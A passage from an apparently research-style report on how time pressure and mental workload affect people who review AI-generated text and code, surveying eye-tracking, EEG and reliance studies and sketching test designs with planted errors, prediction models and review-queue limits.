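Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that people can follow more bad advice when hurried. Online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Hurried participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could keep working after it reached zero. The table shows results from the second experiment, in which 316 people worked either with or without the timer.

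| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice followed, when advice came first | 41% | 59% |
| Bad advice followed, when advice came after the person's own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Time per alien, when advice came first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Accuracy score, when advice came first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |

When advice came first, people followed significantly more bad advice with the timer, but their accuracy barely fell because most of the advice was good. Hurried people also did much better with the AI than without it. An employer who looked only at accuracy would therefore not notice that people were following more bad advice.

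Half of the "bad" recommendations were for an inferior medicine that was still correct, so the 59% is not the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Some participants would also have chosen the same medicine without advice. To find out how many, the researchers would have to check how often people without AI chose it for the same aliens.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. When advice came first, the timer did not significantly increase the share of bad advice they followed (51% without it, 56% with it). After working with the timer once, people tended to keep up the fast pace in later blocks without it. The same carryover could make the effect of deadlines look too small in a review test that mixes time limits within a session. A sensible check is to compare the untimed blocks with the results of a separate group of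 reviewers who never see a deadline.

In another study, subtitled *The impact of time pressure*, Manzey and colleagues gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure made decisions worse. An automated aid reduced this effect, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used a simulated medical task in which people searched for target letters. Limits of a few seconds wouldn't make sense for reviewing text, which can require consulting another document, whereas people in both of these tasks could recognise the target by looking at it.

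The effect of time pressure also depends on when the deadline falls. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to change it usually made them rely on the AI less. Reviewers of AI-written text normally see the AI's version first, and that order led to more overreliance among hurried participants in the alien puzzles. For a few important figures, an organisation could ask reviewers to find the value in the source before they see the summary.

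### Reading code with an AI

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) is the code study closest to ordinary review. The researchers recorded the gaze of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. The same passage carried the label for some practitioners but not for others.

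The label made people look at code for longer, especially complex code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. The average length of their saccades didn't change, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that people reviewed the code no more thoroughly. But a reviewer who goes back to check a line can make saccades of the same length as one who reads it once. The label also included the instructions supposedly given to the language model, and 14 of the 32 practitioners used these in their review. Some looked back and forth between the instructions and the code, so they may have spent part of the extra time comparing the two.

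Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, but they chose not to score how many participants found and told them that they would not assess their performance. The researchers can therefore show that a label changes where reviewers spend their time, but not whether it helps them catch errors.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured workload without EEG or eye tracking. Twenty students read short Java programs, some with access to the chatbot Gemini and some without. They had four to six minutes per program, depending on its length, and then answered four questions about it. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated and the student pressed a button. Slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more attention.

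Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI, but their NASA-TLX ratings didn't change significantly. White and colleagues conclude that students did not notice the extra effort. They may be right, but each student gave only six ratings, compared with about 400 reaction times, so the questionnaire was much less likely to detect a small difference. Students scored nearly the same on the questions with AI (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23). The experiment included no planted AI errors, so it can't show whether students were slower because they were checking the chatbot or merely because they were dividing their attention between two screens.

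Even so, the vibration probe could be useful in a review test. It's cheaper than EEG and doesn't require reviewers to listen or look away from the text. Like probe tones, it can't show why someone missed a particular error. It also interferes with typing, so White and colleagues removed responses made while students were typing.

In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed code changes labelled as high or low priority, working at their own pace. They put more visual effort into high-priority changes, but the label didn't affect whether they accepted a change. All the changes were credited to human programmers, and the high-priority label didn't limit the time for checking them.

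It is also unclear whether the eye measures should rise or fall when people work with AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) predicts a lower blink rate when people program without AI. It argues that the number of fixations could rise, because people explore more of the material, or fall, because they concentrate on fewer places.

### Which studies measured error-catching

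The table separates studies that scored people's responses to wrong AI outputs from those that measured only effort, attention or trust.

| Study | People | Measure of attention or workload | Scored responses to wrong AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 54 | Eye tracking, ratings | Yes, as true or false answers |
| Rejc, second experiment | 18 | Eye tracking, ratings | Yes, as wrong steps followed |
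| Zhang and colleagues | 34 | EEG | Yes, as reliance on the AI |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 159 and 316 | None | Yes, but combined with inferior advice |
| Roeder and colleagues | 34 | EEG | No, only trust and brain responses |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 | Eye tracking | No, only attention |
| White and colleagues | 20 | Vibration probe, ratings | No, only effort and comprehension |
| Yabesi and colleagues | 37 | Eye tracking | No, the code was credited to people |

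None of these studies combines EEG, eye tracking, planted AI errors and several time limits. An experimenter can't simply piece the answer together from their separate results, because the tasks are too different. For example, the share of bad advice that people followed rose from 41% to 59% on logic puzzles, but nobody knows what an EEG recording would have shown while people solved them.

### What has to change from the radar task

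As with the wrong dose and the medical record, an AI-written claim and the evidence against it each need an area of interest. Some claims need more than two areas. If a summary says that costs rose by 12%, the reviewer has to find the costs for both years and calculate the change. In code, the evidence may be a function definition elsewhere in the file. The experimenter should also mark areas around some correct claims, to measure how long each reviewer normally looks at a correct one.

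The mental load results in the fact-checking study suggest that the eight-block calibration described earlier should cover work with and without advice. Four blocks could include advice and four could omit it, with two easy and two hard blocks in each group. The experimenter can then train the index on the blocks without advice and test it on the blocks with advice. If the index no longer separates easy outputs from hard ones, it needs a separate calibration for work with advice.

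A test of advice needs some items with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of planted errors when an AI checker points them out, 70% when there is no advice and 45% when the checker wrongly reports no errors. Correct advice then raises the catch rate by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 25. Without the no-advice items, the experimenter would see only a 50-point gap and couldn't tell how much of it came from the wrong advice.

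When there is no advice, the advice panel should stay on the screen and show a neutral message about as long as the usual advice. Otherwise, gaze and pupil size may change because the page looks different. The advice should be wrong much less often than in the fact-checking study, where it was wrong 50% of the time, or reviewers will learn to ignore the AI. Each person will then see few items with wrong advice, so the test needs more reviewers.

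Reviewers may not have time to finish reading a long output, a problem that short radar scenarios don't create. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read a 1,200-word report once, without checking anything. With a two-minute limit, they can read 40% of it. If the planted errors are spread evenly and the reviewer reads from the top, they won't see 60% of the errors, however alert they are.

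The experimenter should therefore report how much of each output the reviewer read, and the catch rate both for all errors and for the errors the reviewer reached. Suppose a reviewer reaches 16 of 40 errors and catches 13. They catch 33% of all the errors but 81% of those they reach, so they need more time or shorter outputs. The 81% may overstate their ability to detect errors, though, because a skilled reviewer under pressure will pick out the passages where errors are easiest to find. It is fairer to compare the 81% with how often other reviewers catch the same 16 errors without a time limit.

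If no eye tracker is available, the experimenter can hide the text and let reviewers uncover one part at a time. Rieger and colleagues had people uncover luggage images with the mouse and recorded how much of each image they had inspected before deciding. With text, this method would slow reading and make comparing two passages awkward, so the time limits would have to be longer.

### A summary with one false figure

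Suppose an AI has written a 90-word summary of a housing association's annual report. The summary contains six figures. It states that the repairs team received 371 complaints, but the table in the report shows 317. Nothing else in the summary contradicts the wrong figure, so the reviewer can find the error only by checking the report.

The summary is on the left of the screen and the source on the right, with the decision buttons below. The experimenter draws one area of interest around "371 complaints" in the summary and another around "317" in the source's table, then draws a similar pair for each of the five correct figures. The reviewer normally takes 90 seconds for an output of this kind and now has 45. The table below shows a plausible gaze path for someone who catches the error.

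| Time | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| 0–6.0 s | Reads the first sentence and the start of the second |
| 6.0–6.6 s | Looks at "371 complaints" |
| 6.6–9.4 s | Searches the table in the source |
| 9.4–10.0 s | Looks at "317" |
| 10.0–10.9 s | Looks back at "371", then at "317" again |
| 10.9–11.6 s | Clicks on "371" to mark it as doubtful |
| 11.6–42 s | Reads the rest and checks some of the other figures |
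| 42 s | Rejects the summary |

The second look at each figure is the best sign that the reviewer noticed the mismatch. To check this, the experimenter shows other reviewers the same summary with the correct figure. If they take a second look just as often, it is only a habit.

The score depends on both gaze and response. A look counts only if it lasts at least half as long as the reviewer normally spends on such a figure, here 0.3 seconds.

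| What the reviewer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Looks at both figures, marks "371" and rejects the summary | Caught |
| Marks "371" and rejects the summary without looking at "317" | Caught, but recorded as possibly a guess |
| Approves without looking at both figures | Missed: unviewed |
| Looks at both, marks nothing and approves | Missed: unnoticed |
| Looks at both, marks "371" but approves | Missed: misjudged |
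| Marks only a correct figure and rejects the summary | Missed, with the wrong mark recorded separately |
| Runs out of time before deciding | Missed, recorded separately as a timeout |

The experimenter can also estimate in advance how many errors reviewers will miss because of the time limit. At 240 words a minute, the summary takes 22.5 seconds to read. In the gaze path above, checking one figure takes another 5 seconds, from 6.6 to 11.6 seconds. Reading the summary and checking all six figures therefore takes at least 52.5 seconds.

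| Time limit | Time left after reading | Figures the reviewer can check | Highest expected catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 s | 45.5 s | 6 | 100% |
| 45 s | 22.5 s | 4 | 67% |
| 30 s | 7.5 s | 1 | 17% |

The last column assumes that reviewers choose which figures to check at random and never guess. A reviewer who catches 65% of such errors in 45 seconds is doing about as well as the limit allows. If they catch only 30%, the deadline can't fully explain the misses, and the gaze data may show whether they skipped the source or looked at both figures without noticing the difference.

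In this example, EEG can give only a rough estimate of workload. The 5-second check contains two full two-second windows, too few for a reliable reading, while the whole 42 seconds contain 21. The experimenter should therefore record a single value per output for frontal theta, parietal alpha and brightness-corrected pupil size, along with the time limit, the kind of advice and the score.

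## Testing whether workload readings predict missed errors

Sensors are worth using in AI review only if they improve on what the organisation can already predict, from information it has, about which errors a reviewer will miss. A clock and a record of how hard each error is to spot cost almost nothing, so the experimenter should build the best prediction possible without sensors, then add the workload reading and measure how much the prediction improves.

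### A baseline without sensors

The outcome is a miss on a planted error, scored 1 if the reviewer missed it and 0 if they caught it. The usual method for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. If the probability of a miss is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance of a miss means odds of 0.25. The baseline model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃R + b₄R² + b₅H + person + error

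- T is time pressure, the share of the reviewer's normal time that the limit takes away. It is 0 without a limit and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.67 at the three tighter levels.
- D is difficulty, the share of pilot reviewers who missed the error without a time limit.
- R is response time, divided by the reviewer's normal time for an output of that length.
- H is time on task, in hours since the session began.

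The last two terms account for some reviewers missing more errors than others, and some errors being harder to catch than they seemed in the pilot. The model has no estimate of the person term for a new reviewer, so it uses the average.

The model includes a squared term for response time because very fast and very slow decisions can both be associated with missed errors. Reviewers may decide quickly because they are skimming, or slowly because they are stuck. Without the squared term, the workload reading could appear to predict misses that response time alone would predict.

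Response time is known only after the reviewer decides, so a model that includes it can pick outputs for a second check but can't warn the reviewer before the decision. To warn the reviewer, the experimenter has to use response times from the previous few outputs instead.

### Adding the workload reading

The second model adds two terms to the baseline:

c₁W + c₂W²

W is the number of standard deviations a workload reading is above or below the reviewer's own average. The experimenter calculates the average and standard deviation from that day's calibration blocks. The squared term lets the predicted risk of a miss rise at both high and low W, because overload and underload may both cause misses. Theta, alpha and pupil size should each have their own version of the model, since they often indicate different levels of workload.

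Suppose c₁ is 0.10, c₂ is 0.25, and a reviewer with an average reading has a 20% chance of missing a particular error.

| Workload reading, W | Added to the log odds | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 | 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 45% |

With c₂ = 0.25, a reading two standard deviations above or below average adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the log odds of a miss. This multiplies the odds by about 2.7, before counting the smaller effect of c₁. A model with only the linear term would have predicted slightly lower odds of a miss at low readings than at average ones.

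The curve doesn't help with a reviewer who has given up, because their workload reading can fall back to its untimed level. The baseline could detect this case from the response time, because such a reviewer decides long before the time limit.

The timing of the reading also matters. A reviewer who spots a wrong figure will probably check it again, which takes effort. Their workload then rises because they caught the error, so low readings will seem to predict misses even if they can't warn of one beforehand. To avoid this, the experimenter can use the reading from the 20 seconds or so before the reviewer first looks at the error. Repeating the analysis with readings taken after that first look would show how much of the apparent prediction comes from reviewers reacting to errors they caught.

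### What counts as a better prediction

The experimenter should compare the two models on people whose data weren't used to fit them. A statistically significant c₂ isn't enough, because with thousands of decisions even a tiny effect can be significant. The invented results below are for 16 such people, who missed 691 of 2,560 planted errors.

| | Baseline | Baseline plus workload |
|---|---|---|
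| AUC | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Actual miss rate where the model predicted 30% | 31% | 37% |
| Misses found when 10% of caught errors trigger a false alert | 276 (40%) | 297 (43%) |

The AUC measures how well each model ranks misses above catches. The second row shows calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed miss rates. A model can rank outputs well and still be badly calibrated, which matters if an employer uses the predicted risks to decide how many outputs need a second reader.

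The last row is the most useful because it counts misses that somebody could still correct. Both models raise about 187 false alerts, but the one that uses sensor data finds 21 more misses. An organisation might accept that trade for drug doses but not for marketing copy. Before the test, it should decide how many extra misses the sensors would need to catch to justify the equipment. In ordinary work, most alerts would fall on outputs with no error.

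To test whether the gap of 21 between the models could be luck, the experimenter draws 16 reviewers at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. The experimenter does this a few thousand times. Each draw must select reviewers rather than single decisions, because one reviewer's decisions resemble each other.

### Telling easy from hard is a different problem

Most studies of workload indices report how well the index separates an easy condition from a hard one. An index can do this perfectly without improving predictions of missed errors.

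Suppose a reviewer checks 80 outputs with easy errors and misses 8, then checks 80 with hard errors and misses 32. An EEG index is low for every easy output and high for every hard one, so it separates the two groups with 100% accuracy. An alert on every high reading would flag 32 of the 40 missed errors, but the difficulty rating alone would flag the same 80 outputs. Among the hard outputs, the index is equally high for the 32 errors the reviewer missed and the 48 they caught, so it can't be used to choose which ones to recheck.

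A workload reading is useful only if it varies with missed errors among outputs of the same difficulty, reviewed under the same time limit. c₁ and c₂ measure this relationship once the model includes the baseline terms.

### How overlapping windows leak information

Data leakage means that information about the test data gets into the training data, so the model seems better than it is. The fatigue study by Song and colleagues clearly has this problem, which they acknowledge. They cut eye and heart recordings from 34 people into five-second windows starting every two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared three seconds of data. Every window from a scenario also had the same label, taken from the person's fatigue rating at the end.

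They then put a random 80% of the windows in the training set. A typical window overlaps with four others, two on each side. The chance that all four of a test window's neighbors were also in the test set was 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost every test window shared part of its signal, and its label, with a training window. The AUC was 0.93 with this split and 0.60 when they tested the model on people left out of the training data.

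Random splits inflated the accuracy even when Schroeder and colleagues used two-second windows that did not overlap.

A classifier can also learn to recognise people. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used EEG from 121 children, about half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and 149 adults, two-thirds of them with Parkinson's disease. When windows from the same person could be in both the training and test sets, a classifier identified the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for patients and for healthy people) of 95.6% in the children and 92.0% in the adults. When the classifier was tested only on people it had not been trained on, balanced accuracy fell to 61.0% and 56.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

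The effect should be smaller for missed errors, because every reviewer has both catches and misses, whereas a diagnosis is the same across all of a person's recordings. But some reviewers miss far more errors than others, so a model that identifies those reviewers from their EEG can still score well without detecting anything about their state at the time.

The amount by which leakage inflates accuracy also varies. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) examined 23 tasks recorded with a method that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Splitting each person's trials into consecutive blocks instead of shuffling them lowered average accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and four tasks accounted for most of the drop. Readers can't tell from a shuffled result alone whether accuracy is inflated by one percentage point or thirty.

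### Holding out whole people

For cross-person validation with 64 reviewers, the experimenter can divide them into eight groups of eight, fit both models on seven groups, test the models on the eighth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. All of a reviewer's windows, outputs and sessions stay in the same group.

*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that choosing features or electrodes before splitting the data also leaks information, so the experimenter has to repeat that choice within each training set, and do the same for the alert threshold. Difficulty ratings must come from the pilot reviewers, because ratings based on the main test would include the misses the model is supposed to predict. Each planted error should be one row in the analysis, with one reading, however many EEG windows went into it.

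The test may use a new reviewer's calibration blocks to set their personal average, because an employer could collect those before work starts, but including later data is a mistake. Song and colleagues adjusted their model to each new person with a random sample of that person's windows, and acknowledge that this let overlapping windows back into both sets. They recommend using an earlier, continuous stretch of the recording instead.

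The experimenter should also hold out some of the planted errors from the model's training data. Otherwise the result applies to new reviewers only when they check the same material as the reviewers in that data.

### Attempts to predict single misses

*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) came closer than most studies to the analysis that AI review needs. Its 21 participants watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of the screen. The dots normally turned away before reaching the object, and participants had to press a button when one failed to turn. Each person missed about 58 of the dots that failed to turn. The researchers recorded magnetic fields from the brain, which requires a much larger machine than an EEG cap.

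The researchers first trained classifiers to use the brain signal to infer how far a dot was from the object. They predicted that the person would miss a dot if the classifiers did unusually badly on it. They set the cut-off for "unusually badly" using data from the other participants.

The paper originally reported that the predictions were 68% accurate soon after a dot appeared and up to 85% accurate as it approached the centre. In a *Correction* (2023), the researchers explained that samples from the same trial had been in both the training and test sets. When they kept each trial's samples in one set, accuracy fell to 59% and 65.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A reported difference in how brain regions shared information before misses also disappeared.

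The corrected result is still better than chance, and the prediction was about 64% accurate 0.8 seconds before the person had to respond. But people missed only about 58 of the 960 dots they monitored. If the method is equally accurate for missed dots and other dots, roughly nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

*The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) describes two other studies that found EEG changes before lapses. In one, alpha power rose up to 20 seconds before errors, and in the other it rose about 10 seconds before missed targets. This would be early enough to help a reviewer, but both results are averages over many lapses, and alpha power also often rises when no lapse follows.

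*On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Nine commercial pilots did several tasks at once on a tablet, in a laboratory and then in a small aircraft, including during steep spirals at twice normal gravity. In flight, EEG distinguished errors from other events with 86.8% accuracy, even for pilots left out of the training data. But the method detected errors rather than predicting them, using one-second windows to capture the brain's response in the half-second after an error. The researchers also used equal numbers of errors and non-errors. A reviewer who believes a false figure may have no such response, because nothing tells them they have made a mistake. McGuire and Moshfeghi chose not to study how errors related to workload.

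Situation awareness, knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next, may be a better target than workload. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used EEG and eye tracking from 30 people to predict their scores on situation awareness tests. On new observations, the models explained between 16% and 48% of the variation in scores, leaving at least half unexplained.

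### What the controller studies have established

Twenty of the 34 studies in the review by Aich and colleagues developed a predictive model, with reported accuracies from 64% to 100%. Only two of the 20 tried to predict a failure. One classified missed warnings, and the other predicted when controllers would forget something. The other 18 classified a state, such as fatigue or high workload.

Thirteen of the 20 studies tested their model only on people whose data had also trained it, so the range of accuracies is misleading. The 100% comes from the three-electrode study in which every controller did the scenarios in the same order. The 64% comes from a 2021 study by Kamrud and colleagues, which tested its model on new people and a different task. The lowest score may therefore be among the most informative. The review also lists Pan and colleagues' 83.5% accuracy as a cross-person result,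 but their accuracy on new people was 59.4%, below the reported range.

Aich and colleagues set four minimum conditions for using such a system in operations.

| Condition | Equivalent in AI review |
|---|---|
| Validation on new people who are representative of working controllers | Testing on reviewers who do the actual job, with none of their data in the training set |
| Validation during real shifts | Planted errors in the ordinary queue |
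| Reporting of sensitivity and false alarms at a realistic threshold | Misses found at a rate of false alerts that the organisation can tolerate |
| A defined action when the system detects a decline | A decision in advance about what each alert will trigger |

None of the 34 studies met all four criteria. The two EEG systems that switched automation on or off (Aricò et al.; Di Flumeri et al.) met only the last. Aich and colleagues did not search IEEE Xplore or the ACM Digital Library, the two main engineering and computing databases, so they may have missed relevant work, but a few more studies would be unlikely to fill so wide a gap.

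### How many people and how many errors

Fitting a model to predict missed errors requires enough misses in the data. In the design with 40 planted errors at each of four time limits, a reviewer who misses 27% of them misses about 43. Sixteen such reviewers miss about 691, which is plenty for estimating the eight coefficients in the larger model. At a workplace error rate of one in 500, the same 16 people would have to check about 1.3 million outputs to encounter the 2,560 errors that this design shows them.

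The number of people is the tighter constraint. Aggul's data contained about 15,000 EEG windows but came from only 121 children, so the best model's balanced accuracy of 73% had a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 80%. More windows per child would have barely narrowed the interval.

The same is true of errors per reviewer. Suppose adding sensors raises the share of misses found by an average of 3 percentage points, and the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points. Because each person has only 43 misses, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 6 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points.

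| Design | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| 16 people, 160 errors each | 2.5 points |
| 16 people, 320 errors each | 2.3 points |
| 32 people, 160 errors each | 1.8 points |
| 64 people, 160 errors each | 1.25 points |

Doubling the number of errors in the test hardly helps, because it reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance. With 16 people, the 95% interval for the gain from the sensors runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the sensors could be useless or very good. With 64 people, it runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

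Most controller studies had between 10 and 30 participants. Aich and colleagues consider 20 to 30 enough to detect a medium-sized change within the same people, although a standard paired test needs about 34. They say that comparing two separate groups takes 64 people per group, and that a claim about new people needs a considerably larger and more varied sample than a within-person study. A first review test with 16 people can therefore show whether time pressure changes a workload reading, but it will rarely show whether the reading predicts missed errors in other people.

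### Estimating capacity from the surroundings

An organisation may be able to estimate how much attention its reviewers have left without measuring the reviewers themselves. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarines. A technician on watch operates the combat system and, in the paper's scenario, also has to review an AI's explanations of possible cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. EEG caps and eye trackers would be impractical there, so the estimate would use the records the submarine already keeps of its activity.

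The system uses simple rules to estimate workload from those records. The estimate is high if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. It is low if the submarine is deep or the displays are running a training exercise. The system treats a higher estimate as a sign that the technician has less capacity.

The system combines this estimate with the risk of each AI explanation to decide how closely a person should check the explanation. It can file the explanation without review, show the technician only the riskiest step, request a full check, or send it to a team on shore if there is a connection. When capacity is low, only the riskiest explanations reach the technician. When outside connections are active, a separate estimate of exposure to attack brings the risk threshold for review back down, so that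 a busy crew doesn't automatically get less protection.

Conklin and colleagues have not tested any of this with people. They call their central claim, that such records predict how much worse people get at reviewing, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and say that the rules still need calibrating. They would consider it worth publishing if the surroundings added nothing to the AI's own confidence scores. The paper is also inconsistent about one of its main inputs. Its description of the capacity estimate includes active communication links, but in its table of rules, communications affect only exposure, not workload.

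The idea is nevertheless easy to test in AI review, where the equivalent records are the queue length, the number of outputs that arrived in the past ten minutes, interruptions, and the time since the last break. The experimenter can add these to the baseline before adding the sensor readings. In a controlled test, the time limit and time on task already provide much of the same information, so the comparison will be more informative in a real queue, where conditions change in unplanned ways.

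Estimates based only on records of the surroundings, such as the queue and the clock, are the same for two reviewers working under the same conditions, even if one slept for three hours and the other for eight. If EEG or pupil size can predict misses at all, they are most likely to improve on these estimates by detecting such differences between reviewers.

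## Acting on a reading of overload and protecting the people measured

An organisation can use the results of a review test in two ways. It can set limits in advance, such as a maximum number of outputs per reviewer per hour, or it can measure reviewers while they work and step in when a reading suggests overload. Setting limits is simpler because it relies directly on catch rates and nobody has to wear a sensor.

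### From a catch rate to a limit on the queue

In the earlier invented results, 16 reviewers caught 86% of planted errors without a time limit, 84% at three-quarters of their normal time, 70% at half and 52% at a third. Suppose an organisation has 1,200 outputs to check each day, 24 of which contain an error, and reviewers normally spend 90 seconds on each output. The table assumes that reviewers use all the time they have.

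| Time per output | Outputs per hour | Reviewer-hours per day | Errors released per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 40 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 68 s | 53 | 22.5 | 3.8 |
| 45 s | 80 | 15 | 7.2 |
| 30 s | 120 | 10 | 11.5 |

Raising review time from 45 to 68 seconds per output takes 7.5 more reviewer-hours a day and stops about 3.4 more errors, or roughly two hours per error. Raising it from 68 to 90 seconds takes another 7.5 hours but stops only half an error more. Unless errors are very harmful, 68 seconds per output, or 53 outputs an hour, is therefore a sensible limit.

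A manager who set the pace by counting the errors each reviewer finds per hour would set it too fast. A reviewer finds about 1.2 errors an hour at 120 outputs an hour, compared with 0.9 at 53, but only because the reviewer sees more errors at the faster pace, and misses three times as many.

The limit also determines staffing. With a ten-minute break every hour, 22.5 hours of checking takes 27 hours of paid time, which requires four people on seven-hour shifts. This leaves almost no slack for a busy day, so the organisation needs either a fifth person or permission to leave some outputs until the next morning.

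The organisation should also use the test to decide when reviewers take breaks. If reviewers with the same time limit start to miss more errors after 50 minutes, they should have a break before then. If the workload index rises at 68 seconds per output while the catch rate hardly changes, the organisation should test that pace over a full shift before adopting it, because reviewers may not be able to sustain the extra effort.

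Errors are usually rarer at work than in a test, so it is safer to base the limit on the lower end of the confidence interval and then check it by planting errors in the ordinary queue.

### A display that responded to EEG

Aricò and colleagues tested the other approach, reacting to workload during the task. Their 12 participants were finishing a three-year course at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. After the calibration described earlier, each student handled two 15-minute scenarios on a realistic simulator. Traffic was light for the first five minutes, built up over the next five and stayed heavy for the last five. In one scenario the EEG index controlled the radar display, and in the other the software recorded the index but did not use it to change the display.

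Whenever the index rose above the student's personal threshold, the display hid aircraft that would not enter the sector and showed only critical alerts. It also highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio and marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour. These changes switched off when the index fell. Aricò and colleagues call this adaptive automation, but the software didn't take over any of the students' tasks.

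| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display changes in heavy and light traffic | More frequent in heavy traffic | 0.04 |
| EEG index in heavy traffic, adaptive and fixed display | Lower with the adaptive display | 0.04 |
| EEG index in light traffic, adaptive and fixed display | No significant difference | 0.95 |
| EEG index with the fixed display, heavy and light traffic | Higher in heavy traffic | 0.03 |
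| EEG index with the adaptive display, heavy and light traffic | No significant difference | 0.65 |
| NASA-TLX rating, adaptive and fixed display | Lower with the adaptive display, but not significantly | 0.068 |
| Response times, adaptive and fixed display | Faster with the adaptive display | 0.045 |

The system did what its designers intended, but the evidence that it helped is weak. Four of the seven tests were significant, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.045, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple tests. Its discussion also says that the questionnaire confirmed the fall in workload, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. Each rating covered a whole scenario, including the quiet minutes, so the ratings may have missed a real difference in the busy ones.

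The performance measure was also narrow. It averaged seven durations, such as how long a student took between opening a menu and confirming a turn, and adjusted them for the number of aircraft. The study didn't count missed conflicts, so a student could score well by using the menus quickly while overlooking a conflict.

The study also had no condition in which the improved display stayed on throughout the heavy traffic. Hiding irrelevant aircraft may help everyone whenever the sector is busy, so it is unclear whether the EEG contributed anything. A less cluttered screen might also change alpha power directly. The paper declares no commercial interest, although it lists BrainSigns among its affiliations and uses the patented algorithm.

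### CODA combined traffic with the controller's state

CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a European project whose partners included BrainSigns, used traffic as well as the controller's mental state to decide when to offer help. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for air traffic research, lists the project's budget as about €2.1 million and its end date as 28 February 2026.

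Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe how the system decides. It rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), both now and in the near future. For each of the three, it calculates:

score = (weight for now × current rating) + (weight for later × predicted rating)

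The two weights add up to 1. If both are 0.5 and task load is medium now but predicted to be high, the score is 2.5. The system compares the highest of the three scores with its thresholds. If that score is above the lower threshold, the system suggests taking over a task and waits for approval. If it is above the higher one, the system starts the handover itself and gives the controller a short time to veto it. A score has to stay above a threshold for a minimum time before the system acts, and the threshold for reducing help is lower than the one for increasing it. Both rules are there to stop the system from switching back and forth.

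A reviewer of AI outputs who has given up may have a low workload reading, but using the highest of the three scores means a long queue would still trigger help. Averaging the scores could let the low reading cancel out the queue.

If CODA's mental-state estimate is missing or unreliable, the system can still suggest help but can't start a handover by itself. It may take over only routine tasks, such as changing a transponder code, and never conflict detection or anything else that keeps aircraft apart.

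Veyrié and colleagues developed these rules in workshops whose participants included eight experienced controllers. The controllers considered five seconds much too short for a veto and preferred 10 or 15. They wanted to see details of their mental state only on request, because constant feedback could distract them. They suggested alerting a supervisor to overload or fatigue, and said they didn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work.

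*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a final simulation that supported that warning. Four controllers worked with the system in Madrid in March 2025. The prototype assigned whole flights to an AI assistant, either with the controller's approval or automatically. There were fewer conflicts at peak traffic, and Bonelli reports better vigilance and less stress and fatigue. But mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. A notice from CODA nevertheless lists workload among the improvements.

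Four participants are too few to establish either the improvements or the lack of change in workload. The project reached the second of nine technology readiness levels, at which developers have formulated a concept but not yet proved it experimentally. Bonelli describes the project's predictions of stress and vigilance as less accurate than those of workload and fatigue. In *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026) say that their results only "partially validate" the model's initial settings.

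### When the automation takes over the check

An assistant that changes a transponder code relieves an air traffic controller of a side task. A reviewer of AI outputs has few side tasks because their main job is to check outputs. If software approves outputs whenever the reviewer is overloaded, it will reduce their workload, but people will check fewer outputs.

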